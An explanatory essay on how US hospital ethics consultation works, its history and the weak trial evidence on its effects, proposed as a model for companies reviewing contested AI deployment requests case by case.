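# Hospital ethics consultation as a model for reviewing hard AI deployment decisions case by case

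## What is clinical ethics consultation, and which AI decisions resemble its cases?

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service in which a person, team or committee helps those involved in a patient's care to resolve an ethical question about that case. *Klinische Ethikberatung* (Masel, Faihs and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of consultations in the United States at about 68,000 a year, or 0.16% of inpatient admissions. Companies that provide AI models also face hard cases, when someone wants to use a model in a way that the company's written rules neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid, or that they generally forbid but may allow by exception. Could these companies decide such cases with the help of a similar service, which advises on one case at a time when somebody asks?

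In a typical hospital case, Helga Wanglie, a woman in her eighties, was in a persistent vegetative state, with no awareness of herself or her surroundings. Her physicians wanted to stop life support because they considered it futile, but her husband felt that her life was worth continuing. Hoffmann and Tarzian use the dispute in *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees* to illustrate how physicians and families can weigh the benefits and burdens of treatment differently. A more accurate prognosis would probably not have resolved the dispute, since the two sides could agree on her medical condition and still disagree about whether to prolong her life.

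In a hypothetical AI case, a company sells access to a model under rules that permit general health information but forbid diagnosis without a clinician's review. A chain of rural clinics wants the model to sort patients' overnight messages by urgency, so that the only nurse on the morning shift can read the most urgent first. The model would not diagnose anyone, but a patient having a heart attack might wait for hours if it ranked their message too low. The clinics reply that the nurse now reads messages in order of arrival, which they say is worse. The company's sales staff want to agree, its safety staff are uneasy, and the rules do not settle the matter.

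Aulisio (2016), in *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?*, argues that hospitals came to need ethics committees because technology had created options that once seemed unthinkable, the resulting questions depended on values that science could not supply and the people involved did not share, and the decision could not wait long. The clinics' request fits that description fairly well. But unlike Wanglie, whose husband could speak for her, the clinics' patients have no voice in the conversation between the clinics and the AI company, which earns money if it agrees.

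### The definition

The review draft of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's US professional society, defines a case consultation as a response to a question from a patient, relative, clinician, administrator or other interested party who wants to resolve uncertainty or conflict about values in the care of "a specific patient in real-time." An older definition from 2011, which ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* repeats, covered value-laden concerns anywhere in health care. The draft assigns general policy questions to a separate activity, organizational ethics. In its example, deciding whether to switch off one patient's pacemaker calls for case consultation, which normally includes talking to that patient or whoever decides for them.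 Whether the hospital should switch off pacemakers at all is an organizational question that may lead to a new policy.

The same draft makes ethics facilitation the standard method. The consultant helps the parties find an ethically acceptable agreement but does not decide for them. The consultant may still recommend a course of action, and should advise against an unethical one.

Most services act when someone involved in a case asks. ASBH holds that nobody in authority, including the physician in charge, should be able to veto a request. Hospitals seem to have largely accepted this. In a survey of 600 randomly selected US hospitals, summarized in the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), every hospital let anyone involved in a case request a consultation. ASBH's draft goes further and includes a specific request in its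 definition of case consultation, which is narrower than some practice. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a systematic review of controlled trials, also covers proactive consultation, which needs no request. In one of its trials, an ethicist intervened whenever a patient had spent five days or more in intensive care, hoping to prevent open conflict. Hospital policy can also make consultation mandatory in defined circumstances. Even then, the resulting advice may leave the decision with whoever already had the authority to make it.

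### From selection committee to advisory service

Hospital ethics committees began as decision-makers rather than advisers. At Swedish Hospital in Seattle, Belding Scribner developed a permanent shunt that allowed repeated dialysis through the same blood vessels; the earlier method could use each artery and vein only once. The hospital opened 17 outpatient places but soon had far more candidates. Scribner saw that doctors could tell who needed dialysis but had no medical basis for choosing who should get it. So in the early 1960s he appointed a surgeon and a group of laypeople, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labor leader, to set nonmedical criteria. According to Aulisio, the members considered each candidate's age, sex, marital status, net worth and "future potential," among other things. Press coverage caused an uproar. Critics objected that the members were judging people's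 social worth, and the group became notorious as the "God Committee."

The Quinlan case gave hospital ethics committees a legal role. In April 1975, Karen Quinlan, aged 21, lost consciousness after an overdose and never regained awareness. Some months later, her parents asked the hospital to take her off the respirator. Her doctors refused, so her father went to court, and in March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in his favor. According to the abridged judgment in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study*, the guardian and family must agree to withdrawal, and the attending physicians must conclude that she has no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and that life support should stop. The physicians must then consult the hospital's "Ethics Committee." If the committee agrees with the prognosis, they may withdraw life support, and nobody involved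 faces civil or criminal liability.

The judges had taken the idea from an article by Karen Teel, a pediatrician, but they changed it. Teel described committees of physicians, social workers, attorneys and theologians that talked through a dilemma, shared the burden of judgment and mostly had only advisory status. The court asked its committee a medical question, whether the patient could recover, and made legal protection depend on the answer. Pope notes that the original concept was in practice a "prognosis committee" of physicians, though it quickly became multidisciplinary. Present-day consultation resembles Teel's proposal much more than the court's.

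Estimates of how fast ethics committees spread differ. Aulisio reports that 1 percent of US hospitals had one in the early 1980s, while Hoffmann and Tarzian cite American Hospital Association surveys that found 26 percent in 1983. Both report that most hospitals had a committee before the end of that decade and over 90 percent had one by the late 1990s. During the 1980s, a presidential commission, the hospital association and the American Medical Association all endorsed the committees, partly as a way to keep judges and government investigators out of treatment decisions.

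In 1992 the body that accredits most US hospitals, now called the Joint Commission, began requiring the "mechanism" for ethical issues that it had previously recommended. Most hospitals already had a committee by then, so the rule completed the spread of committees but didn't start it. The rule didn't specify a form, so a hospital could comply without a committee that ever saw a patient. *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023) reports that the accreditor retired the requirement in February 2023, then issued a revised text that took effect that August. The new text, in the Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues*, is still loose. It calls for a process through which staff, patients and families can address ethical issues, and the accreditor described it as a longstanding expectation.

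### How consultation differs from its neighbors

Institutions have other ways to deal with contested decisions, and people easily confuse them with consultation. Four questions help to tell them apart.

| | Who starts it? | When? | Who decides? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical ethics consultation | Anyone involved in the case; sometimes the consultant or a hospital policy | While the decision is still open | The patient, the patient's surrogate or the clinicians | Usually not |
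| Upfront review board | The person who wants to run the project | Before the project starts | The board | Yes |
| Court | A party to the dispute | Usually after talks have failed | A judge | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Compliance check | Compliance staff, or someone who reports a breach | On a schedule or after a report | Compliance staff or managers, under an existing rule | Usually, within the institution |
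| Appeal against a penalty | The person who received the penalty | After the penalty | A reviewer with power to change it | Usually |

An upfront review board must approve a project before it can start. The best-known example is the institutional review board for research on people, which the US government made mandatory in the 1970s. The encyclopedia entry *Clinical Ethics* records similar boards for treatment in the 1960s, when some hospitals had committees that approved requests for abortion and sterilization. In 1973 the US Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that made abortion conditional on a committee's approval. Scribner's committee also belongs in this row of the table because it controlled who got a scarce treatment.

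In ASBH's scheme, courts are a last resort for disputes that no fair procedure inside the hospital can settle. Judges have disagreed about how much to leave to hospitals. Soon after Quinlan, the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with terminal cancer who had never been competent to make his own decisions. It held that courts should decide such questions of life and death and not entrust them to any other group, "no matter how highly motivated or impressively constituted." In 1990, however, the District of Columbia's appeals court thought judges were poorly placed to make quick decisions at the bedside and urged legislators to create another tribunal to make them.

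A compliance check determines whether someone has broken a rule. ASBH wants ethics consultants to stay out of that work and never act as "the ethics police," because it believes staff will not bring their doubts to someone who might investigate them. Some hospitals tell the public the same thing. For example, Chester County Hospital's *Ethics consultation* page directs complaints and allegations of misconduct to a separate office. An appeal against a penalty also concerns something already done. A surgeon who contests the loss of operating privileges wants a reviewer to reverse the decision, so advice would be of little use.

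Ethics consultation is usually advisory. Masel and colleagues describe the normal arrangement, in which the recommendation goes into the patient's record and the treating team keeps final responsibility. WellSpan's *Here to Help*, a hospital system's page for patients, likewise calls the options its service presents "advisory only and not binding." But Hoffmann and Tarzian found that some states had given committees real power. Under Texas law as they described it, a committee's decision in a dispute between patient and physicians over life-sustaining treatment was final unless the patient transferred elsewhere. Several other states shielded clinicians from liability if they relied on a committee's advice, which gave physicians worried about lawsuits a reason to follow it even though it was not formally binding.

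### Four kinds of AI case

Deployment-time case review means deciding whether, and on what conditions, a given customer may use an AI system, or whether people may use it for a given purpose. It is separate from deciding whether to train the system or release it generally. *More Process, Less Principles* makes a similar distinction for hospitals that buy AI and robots. These hospitals choose among finished products, so their main ethical problem is deployment, while most published guidance addresses design. An AI provider has more options than those hospitals because it can change the product's safeguards as well as accept or refuse a use.

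An AI company also has more power over the outcome than a hospital does. A competent patient may refuse any treatment, even if an ethics committee disagrees. A California court upheld that right in the 1980s for Elizabeth Bouvia, whose hospital was feeding her by tube against her will. A customer has no comparable right to a model. Hospital ethics consultants often advise people on both sides of a disagreement, each with some authority, whereas consultants at an AI company would mainly advise managers who control access and could ignore the advice.

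The cases that reach those managers are of four kinds, and they resemble hospital cases to different degrees. The examples that follow are invented.

The company's own staff propose new product features. For example, a team might want a companion chatbot to remember what users have confided about their loneliness and bring it up weeks later. The question of whether to allow this arises before launch, and the answer affects every user. In ASBH's terms, it is closer to the general question about pacemakers than to the question about one patient's device. An upfront review board could handle it fairly easily, since the board can withhold approval at that point.

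A customer's proposed use, such as the clinics' plan to sort messages, is the nearest match to a hospital consultation. An identifiable customer makes the request for a particular purpose, and reviewers can ask about details, such as how soon a nurse sees the messages at the bottom of the list. They can also suggest conditions that neither side had thought of. The match is weaker when reviewers have only the customer's account of its plans, because a hospital consultant can read the chart and talk to the patient.

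Requests for an exception or for loosened safeguards start from a clear rule. A security firm might ask for a version of the model that writes working attack code, which the rules forbid, to test its clients' defenses. The decision depends largely on whether the firm is what it claims to be and can keep the tool from others, which are questions of verification as much as of ethics. Someone must then grant or refuse the exception. The closest hospital parallel is a family's demand for treatment that the clinicians think inappropriate. Even ASBH accepts that the full ethics committee may adjudicate such cases.

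A company may have to decide how to respond to one user's conduct. Suppose a man's conversations with the model suggest he is looking for a former partner who moved away to avoid him. If the only question is whether he broke the rules, the case is a compliance matter, and if the company closes his account and he objects, it becomes an appeal. Hospital ethics consultants decline both kinds of work. But the staff may also be unsure whether to warn the woman or tell the police based on messages he believed were private. Hospital ethics committees do hear questions about confidentiality, though the patient usually knows that clinicians are present.

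## What happens in a hospital ethics consultation?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health care system, has a standard procedure for its ethics consultants. VA's primer *Ethics Consultation* (Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2006) calls it CASES, after its five steps: clarify the request, assemble the relevant information, synthesize it, explain the synthesis and support the consultation process. ASBH's account of ethics facilitation describes much the same process, but ASBH's draft often cites the primer and reuses some of its wording, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it seems.

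A hypothetical case based on the dispute over Helga Wanglie can show how the steps fit together. In both, the physicians want to stop the patient's ventilator and her husband objects. The other details are invented.

### From the request to the first visit

Suppose a nurse in intensive care calls the ethics service about a patient she is caring for. VA accepts requests about a current patient only from someone with "standing," meaning a person rightfully involved in the case. That includes close relatives and the clinicians, students and administrators directly responsible for the patient's care, so the nurse qualifies, but a journalist would not. The nurse can't remain anonymous, because VA thinks an anonymous request leaves the consultant with nobody to help and usually amounts to an accusation. She may ask the consultant to keep her name confidential, but the consultant should warn her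 that colleagues might guess it.

The consultant checks that the nurse wants help with uncertainty or conflict about values, and that the question concerns a current patient. If the nurse only wanted to know whether the husband could sue, the consultant would send her to the hospital's lawyers. A question about the chance of recovery would go to a medical specialist, and an allegation that a doctor had altered the chart would go to compliance staff.

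The consultant also asks what kind of help the nurse wants. VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Sample* (2007) describes a 72-year-old man in intensive care. The form has ticks beside a forum for discussion, conflict resolution and an explanation of options, but not beside a recommendation. The nurse might choose the same three. Her physicians might prefer a consultant to persuade the husband to give in, so the consultant explains early on that she will neither take over the decision nor automatically endorse the team's position.

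Both VA and ASBH suggest a response within one business day, or the same day if urgent. The physicians plan to withdraw the ventilator on Friday, so the consultant comes at once. Busy hospitals may keep a consultant on call at night and on weekends, while quieter ones may have an administrator sort the calls. Neither organization wants consultants to give quick, informal advice about a particular patient, even when the answer seems obvious, because the first account of a case is often incomplete.

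Before seeing the patient, the consultant notifies the attending physician, who has overall responsibility for her care. The physician can refuse to take part but cannot stop the consultation, so the nurse who called, though junior, has already opened a discussion that her superiors might have preferred to avoid.

Access is less open in practice than these rules suggest. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports on the national survey of 600 hospitals conducted in 2017 and 2018. Just 2.4% of services required the attending physician's permission for a consultation. However, only 25.3% required anyone to notify the patient or surrogate beforehand, down from 59% in 2000, although ASBH wants notification in nearly every case. At 56% of hospitals, patients and families never requested a consultation. Some families may not need one, but others may not know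 the service exists.

### Gathering the facts and hearing people out

The consultant drafts the ethical question early and returns to it once she knows more. VA suggests asking whether a particular action is ethically justifiable, given a particular uncertainty or conflict about values. Here the consultant might ask whether it is ethically justifiable to withdraw the ventilator, given the conflict between the husband's right to decide for his wife and the physicians' duty not to give treatment that they believe cannot benefit her. Asking only whether further treatment is futile would leave out the husband's side of the dispute.

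She then collects four kinds of information: medical facts, the patient's preferences and interests, the preferences and interests of everyone else involved, and relevant ethics knowledge, which includes professional codes, law, hospital policy and precedents. VA tells consultants to read the chart rather than rely on the requester's summary. It also tells them to visit patients who reportedly cannot respond, because observation sometimes reveals things that nobody has mentioned. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they hear first, so VA advises consultants to consider the opposite of their first impression.

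The word "futile" needs particular care. VA's example is a kidney specialist who calls dialysis futile. She might mean that dialysis cannot safely work, or that it would work but offers too little benefit to a patient with severe cognitive impairment. The second claim includes a value judgment. In the ventilator case, the consultant asks the physicians what they mean by "futile" and learns that the ventilator is keeping the patient alive as intended, but they believe survival without awareness does not benefit her.

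The consultant asks the husband what his wife would say if she could speak, rather than what he wants for her. She looks for an advance directive, a document stating a person's wishes for future care, and checks his account with other relatives. If he says his wife valued life in any condition and their daughter independently agrees, that counts for more than his word alone. Sometimes a clear summary of this information is enough to end a dispute. Here it moves the discussion away from the prognosis, on which everyone already agrees.

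Consultants hear from staff more reliably than from patients or their families. Fox and colleagues found that 91.2% of services often or always had one-on-one discussions with clinical staff, compared with 70% for patients or family members. They also found that 93.2% often or always examined the chart, which is largely the staff's account. Visiting the patient in every formal case was usual at only 32.5% of hospitals. The VA considers a visit desirable unless the patient's perspective is irrelevant to the question, so most hospitals seem to fall short of its standard.

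The same survey found that 56.6% of hospitals held no formal meeting in most cases, which is less worrying. VA advises against calling one automatically, because meetings take many hours of staff time, can intimidate families and give little chance to verify what people say. They are more useful when someone doubts that the others have understood them. The husband has this doubt, so the consultant arranges a meeting and talks to him privately first. At the meeting, she sets ground rules, makes sure he can speak without interruption and asks the physicians to replace words like "unlikely" with numbers where they can. Narva, a practitioner, suggests in an interview with HCPLive (2026) that many cases shift once everyone involved is in the same conversation.

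### Who decides, and between which options?

According to the VA, a surprising number of consultations end once the consultant has clarified who has the right to decide. When a patient cannot decide for herself, her authorized surrogate decides based on her known wishes or, if those are unknown, her best interests. Clinicians decide which treatments are medically acceptable and can therefore be offered.

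Both sides in the ventilator case can appeal to these rules. The husband is the surrogate, while the physicians can argue that the ventilator is no longer appropriate treatment. VA also says that a physician may not decline to offer life-sustaining treatment because he personally thinks the patient's quality of life is very poor, so the consultant would probably conclude that the decision belongs to the husband, provided he is faithful to his wife's values. But the physicians could reply that they are not judging her quality of life, and that permanent unconsciousness makes the treatment medically pointless. If the consultant rejects that reply, she takes a position on part of the dispute, even though her role is to facilitate.

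The consultant also has to analyze the options. VA warns against simply labeling the conflict as one between principles, such as respect for a patient's choices and concern for her welfare, because the labels don't determine what to do. Another approach, casuistry, compares the case with earlier cases that have accepted answers. VA recommends drawing on several methods, since a precedent can mislead if the new case differs in a subtle but important way.

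In this case, the consultant might identify three acceptable options. The team could continue treatment without a time limit, continue it for a month and then meet again, or transfer the patient to a physician willing to treat her. The one-month option is the consultant's own suggestion. She advises against withdrawing the ventilator on Friday over the husband's objection and cites the relevant policies so the physicians can distinguish established standards from her personal opinion.

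In ethics facilitation, the consultant then helps the decision-maker choose. ASBH notes that most recommendations are about process, such as holding another family meeting in a week, and urges consultants to be cautious about recommending a single course when several are acceptable. Suppose the husband accepts the month's delay and the physicians agree to continue. The consultant has changed the range of options and probably prevented the withdrawal on Friday. The husband still decides whether to accept the ventilator on his wife's behalf, and the physicians still control the medical details of her care.

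If the physicians insisted on withdrawal, the consultant could not overrule them. VA would expect her to escalate the matter to someone with authority over them, such as the chief of their service. If an advance directive showed that the patient would have refused the ventilator, the consultant would have grounds to challenge the husband instead. If the dispute remained unresolved, it could go to the full ethics committee for adjudication and, as a last resort, to court.

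Fox and colleagues found that, on average, services recommended a single best course of action in 46.3% of cases, described a range of acceptable actions in 49.6% and made no recommendation in the rest. Services varied widely, with 14.6% never recommending a single course and 7.7% always doing so. The averages don't show how often consultants went beyond facilitation, because in some cases only one option may have been acceptable. But it is hard to believe that only one option was acceptable in every case at the services that always recommended one.

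### The note and the follow-up

The consultant explains the outcome to the nurse, the husband and the physicians, including anyone who disagrees with it. She then writes a note in the patient's chart that sets out the question, the evidence, the options, whether people agreed and what should happen next. VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) also has a space to name the appropriate decision-maker and explain why that person should decide. Comments on how the meeting went, such as who dominated it, belong in the service's internal records.

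Fox and colleagues report that 51.6% of consultations led to a detailed entry in the patient's record, up from 29% in 2000. Another 29.2% led to a brief entry. At hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, however, more than a third of consultations did not appear in the record at all, so a clinician starting the next shift might not know that anyone had discussed the case.

After the month, the consultant asks whether the participants followed the plan and whether it resolved the concern. If the physicians still believe their treatment does the patient no good, she may reopen the process. If someone ignored the plan, VA wants her to find out why. It may have been impractical, the patient's condition may have changed, or a participant who disliked the plan may have undermined it. Her colleagues also review how she handled the case, although few hospitals evaluate their services formally.

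### One consultant, a small team or a full committee

The person who takes the nurse's call must also decide who should handle the case. The table gives VA's assessment of the three forms and the share of US case consultations that Fox and colleagues found for each.

| | Speed | Breadth of view | Cost in staff time | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | Fastest | One person's knowledge, with few checks on bias | Lowest | 25.5% |
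| Small team | Fast enough for urgent cases | Several people, whom the service can choose to suit the case | Intermediate | 52.5% |
| Full committee, typically 6 to 20 people | Slow | Widest, but with a risk of groupthink | Highest | 21.9% |

The ventilator case would suit a small team. One member could visit the patient and talk to her husband while another reviewed the law. The husband would not have to face a roomful of professionals. VA generally reserves solo consultation for the simplest cases and the most proficient consultants. It recommends a committee for difficult cases that might set a precedent or reach the courts or the press. ASBH's more recent draft no longer supports using the full committee for case consultation, though the committee keeps a separate role in adjudication.

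The VA wants every service to use all three forms as cases require, but only 20.5% of hospitals did so. Single consultants were the usual form at 18.6% of hospitals, up from 9% in 2000, and they handled nearly half of all cases at hospitals with at least 400 beds. Fox and colleagues link this increase to workload, since the number of cases nearly doubled between the two surveys while the number of people handling them fell slightly. Large hospitals may therefore use single consultants because they are short of time rather than because their cases are simple.

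### How many cases, and how many hours?

Most hospitals handle few ethics consultations. Fox and colleagues estimate that the national total rose from 35,000 a year to 68,000 between the two surveys, but the median service still handled three a year. Almost all the growth came from hospitals with at least 400 beds. The median was 32 at hospitals with 500 beds or more and one at those with fewer than 100, where over a quarter of services had handled no cases in the past year. A consultant at a small hospital could go years without seeing a dispute like the one over the ventilator.

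Small hospitals' lower patient numbers don't fully explain the gap. In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals: Determinants of Consultation Volume* (2021), Fox and Duke analyzed the same survey and found that size, location and academic affiliation affected the number of consultations mainly through ethics staffing. Hospitals with more ethics staff may uncover more problems, although hospitals with more requests also have more reason to hire staff. *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* (2021), a news article on another part of the survey, reported that the smallest hospitals were the most likely to name underuse as their ethics program's greatest challenge. Some of their staff did not know the service existed or what it was for.

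Newer data suggest higher consultation volumes but come from a less representative group of hospitals. Health Care Ethics USA's *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024) covers 330 hospitals that volunteered data for 2021 after an appeal through ethics mailing lists. They reported 9,759 consultations among 2.78 million admissions, a rate of about 0.35%, roughly twice the national rate that Masel and colleagues give. Hospitals with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 consultations a year. Services with an ethicist on a professional mailing list are probably busier than most, so these figures don't show that consultation has grown since the national survey.

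There are few good measurements of how long each case takes. According to VA guidance, a straightforward consultation typically takes several person-hours, while a complex one may last a week or more and require at least 20 person-hours. In the 2021 data, the volunteer hospitals devoted the equivalent of about 66 full-time staff to ethics services, or roughly 14 hours per consultation, assuming a full-time year of 2,080 hours. The true figure would be lower if those staff also taught and worked on policy, and higher if unpaid colleagues helped.

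Much of the work is unpaid. Danis, Fox and colleagues found in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (2021) that whole ethics programs took an average of 5.6 person-hours a week at the smallest hospitals and 104 at the largest. Yet about three-quarters of hospitals funded no staff time specifically for this work. Fox's explanation in *Survey: Ethics Consultations Gap Widening Between Small and Large Hospitals* (2021) is that small hospitals have too few cases for a separate ethics budget to make sense to them, while the workload at large hospitals may be growing faster than the funding.

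### From single cases to policy

Ethics services also do non-case consultations, which don't concern a current patient. They interpret policies, review documents and analyze past or hypothetical cases. In one of VA's examples, a chief of staff asks how to respond to a physician who works for a drug company and wants to volunteer in a VA clinic, where he would see patients and train junior doctors. The consultant would still clarify the question and gather information, but would have no patient to visit or chart to write in. The national survey suggests that hospitals handle about half as many non-case consultations as case consultations, which brings the total for both kinds to just over 100,000 a year.

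Case consultations can also expose a problem that no single consultation will fix. VA wants consultants to check every case for such problems and to search their records periodically for patterns. It gives the example of a hospital where clinicians keep misunderstanding the rules on withdrawing feeding tubes because the hospital has no clear policy on artificial nutrition. The ethics service should pass such problems to whoever handles them for the whole institution, such as a separate "preventive ethics" team. If the ventilator dispute were the third of its kind in a year, the hospital might need a policy on what happens when a family wants treatment that the physicians consider inappropriate. The policy could set out who gives a second opinion, how long treatment continues in the meantime and when the committee becomes involved, so that the next family knows the procedure in advance.

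It is unclear how often hospitals complete this last step. VA developed its program partly because it had found through its own surveys, interviews and focus groups that ethics committees tended to react to individual cases and neglect the systems behind them. *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap* reports that staff in hospital ethics programs review existing policies more often than they help to develop new ones. At a small hospital, a service that handles three cases a year may also take a long time to see a pattern.

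## Does ethics consultation improve hospital decisions?

Suppose the woman on the ventilator dies three weeks into the month of treatment that her husband and physicians agreed on. A researcher who counts days of life support before death would see three extra weeks and might conclude that the consultation had failed, while one who counts agreements would record a success. The husband might be grateful, and a nurse who thought the treatment cruel might be more distressed than before. None of these results would show whether it was right to keep the patient alive.

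All research on ethics consultation faces the difficulty of defining success. Testing consultants' performance "assumes you have a yardstick of what counts as a successful resolution," an ethics committee member named Brody told American Medical News in 2008, adding that committees do not claim that sort of certainty.

Researchers therefore measure things that might accompany a good decision, such as fewer days of treatment, agreement between the parties, satisfaction, and lower moral distress, which staff feel when they believe they know the right action but cannot take it. Any of these measures can improve while the decision gets worse. Treatment is shorter if a hospital withdraws it from someone who wanted it, and a family may agree out of exhaustion. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, point out that a physician may be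 satisfied only because the consultant adopted his suggestion. A family may be dissatisfied with an excellent consultation because it led to a decision they didn't want.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the effects of ethics consultation. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, mapped the outcomes in 48 studies and found few validated instruments. Quality, which includes satisfaction and perceived usefulness, was the most common kind of outcome, reported in 31 of the studies.

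### Four randomized trials

*Ethical case interventions for adult patients* is a review for Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical evidence. Its search for controlled studies up to September 2018 found only four that qualified. All were randomized trials in intensive care units (ICUs). In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get a consultation, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Together, the four trials used 41 different outcome criteria.

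Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led two of the trials. In both, nurses identified patients whose care involved a conflict about values. A typical conflict was a disagreement between family and staff over whether to continue aggressive care or focus on comfort. The 2000 trial took place at a single hospital. *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) describes the 2003 trial, which covered seven hospitals and 551 patients. For each patient in the consultation group, a researcher offered the treating physician an ethics consultation, which the physician could decline. Of the 278 patients in that group, 211 received one.

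*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) tested ethics consultation for patients after five days in intensive care, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. A trained bioethicist at a San Francisco hospital looked for open or hidden disagreements.

Only the Taiwanese trial by Chen and colleagues tested request-based consultation. Physicians and nurses in three surgical ICUs made 62 requests, and the researchers randomly selected which patients would see a consultant. The others received usual care, which could include family meetings and help from social workers.

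| Trial | Patients: consultation / usual care | Deaths in the hospital: consultation / usual care | Time in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 35 / 35 | 60% / 60% | 9 days shorter with consultation, among patients who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 278 / 273 | 63% / 58% | 1.4 days shorter with consultation, among patients who died |
| Andereck and colleagues | 174 / 210 | 32% / 25% | 11 days in both groups, among patients who died |
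| Chen and colleagues | 33 / 29 | 79% / 72% | Median of 17 days with consultation and 30 without, among all patients |

Consultation seems to shorten treatment only when people already disagree, but no trial has directly compared its effects with and without existing disagreement. The Cochrane reviewers suggest that a lack of disagreement may explain the null result in San Francisco. This is plausible, since a consultant can't resolve a conflict that doesn't exist, and patients without one would dilute any effect. The shorter stays in the other three trials are also less impressive than they look.

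### Why patients who died are a misleading group

In Schneiderman's trials, stays were shorter only among patients who died in the hospital. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that among patients who survived the 2003 trial, clinical outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. Schneiderman's team concentrated on patients who died because it wanted to reduce "nonbeneficial" treatment, which it defined as life-sustaining treatment for people who did not leave the hospital alive.

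That choice gives up much of the protection of randomization. The full groups were comparable, but the consultation itself may have affected who died. For example, a consultation might lead a family to stop life support on the third day for a patient who would have gone home after three weeks in intensive care. That adds a very short stay to the group of patients who died and lowers the group's average, although nobody else's treatment has changed and this patient has lost the chance to recover.

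The extra deaths alone do not account for the 2003 result. In the consultation group 173 patients died, about 13 more than would have died at the usual-care group's death rate. Even if those 13 patients had spent no time in intensive care, they would have lowered the average stay by only about 0.6 days, less than half the reported difference. However, consultation could also have changed which patients died without changing the total much, and the published averages cannot rule that out.

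The results would be hard to interpret even if exactly the same people had died in both groups. Among patients who die in the hospital, a shorter stay usually means an earlier death. Whether that is good depends on whether the patient wanted treatment to stop or hoped for more time. The Cochrane reviewers doubt that "nonbeneficial" is a fair label, because some of the treatment probably matched the patients' own values. Physicians also cannot set out to shorten stays only for patients who will die, since on the third day they do not know for certain who those patients are.

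The 2003 difference is also statistically fragile. The trial reported a p-value of 0.03 for the reduction in ICU days, which is conventionally significant. But the confidence interval the Cochrane reviewers calculated runs from 3.4 days fewer to half a day more, so it includes zero. The two methods probably give different results because a few very long stays distort the averages.

The trials do not show that ethics consultation leaves the death rate unchanged. When the Cochrane reviewers combined all four trials, the risk of death was 10% higher with consultation, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher, so chance could explain the increase. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the US government body that funded the 2003 trial, was too confident when it reported that similar death rates allayed some people's fear that consultation is a polite way to end treatment.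 Nanavaty notes that a five-point difference in deaths might have become significant in a larger trial. Even if consultation did increase deaths, researchers would need to know what the patients had wanted before calling that a harm, since some patients prefer to die without intensive care.

In the 2003 trial, staff at every hospital could still request a consultation for patients in the usual-care group, and 77 of those 273 patients had one. The trial therefore compared offering consultation whenever a nurse noticed a conflict with leaving staff to ask for it. An institution with a request-based service faces the same choice when it considers searching for cases itself. The overlap probably made the effect of consultation look smaller than it would have in a comparison with no consultation.

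### Did consultation produce agreement?

Chen and colleagues measured whether there was a consensus on the goal of care, which is closer to the aim of ethics facilitation. They recorded a consensus for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group and 7 of the 29 in usual care, so there was none in 15% of cases with consultation and 76% without it. The Cochrane review reports this as a risk ratio of 0.20 for failing to reach consensus, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.46. Even at the upper end of that interval, consultation would cut the failures by more than half.

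Unfortunately, the researchers defined consensus differently in the two groups. In usual care, the patient or family and the health care team had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, a case counted as a consensus if someone followed one of the options the consultant had suggested. In the ventilator case, the consultant suggested three options, including a transfer to another physician. If the physicians had arranged the transfer over the husband's objection, the case could still have counted as a consensus.

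The researchers also asked only staff whether there was a consensus, and the staff knew which patients had seen a consultant. They say the staff never knew that the study was measuring consensus. That reduces the temptation to report success, but it doesn't make the two definitions equivalent.

The median hospital stay in the trial was 25 days with consultation and 70 without, but consultation can't explain all of that 45-day difference. Counted from the start of the conflict, the medians were 7 and 21 days, a difference of only 14. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, but patients in usual care had apparently spent much longer in the hospital before the conflict arose, and consultation couldn't have affected that time. With so few patients, chance could easily produce such an imbalance. The 14-day difference may reflect a real effect, but about three-quarters of these patients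 died in the hospital, so much of it may again be due to earlier deaths.

The Cochrane reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest of four levels, for every outcome they examined, which means the four trials cannot show whether consultation works or fails. They counted 1,165 patients across the trials, a small number for outcomes this variable. No trial measured moral distress, quality of life or patients' involvement in decisions.

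*Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 16 studies and came to a more favorable conclusion. It found that consultation shortened ICU stays by an average of 4.65 days. The pooled odds of reaching a consensus were 4.09 times as high with consultation, but the confidence interval ran from 1.01, which is practically no effect, to 16.55. The figures from Taiwan give a much higher odds ratio of about 17.6.

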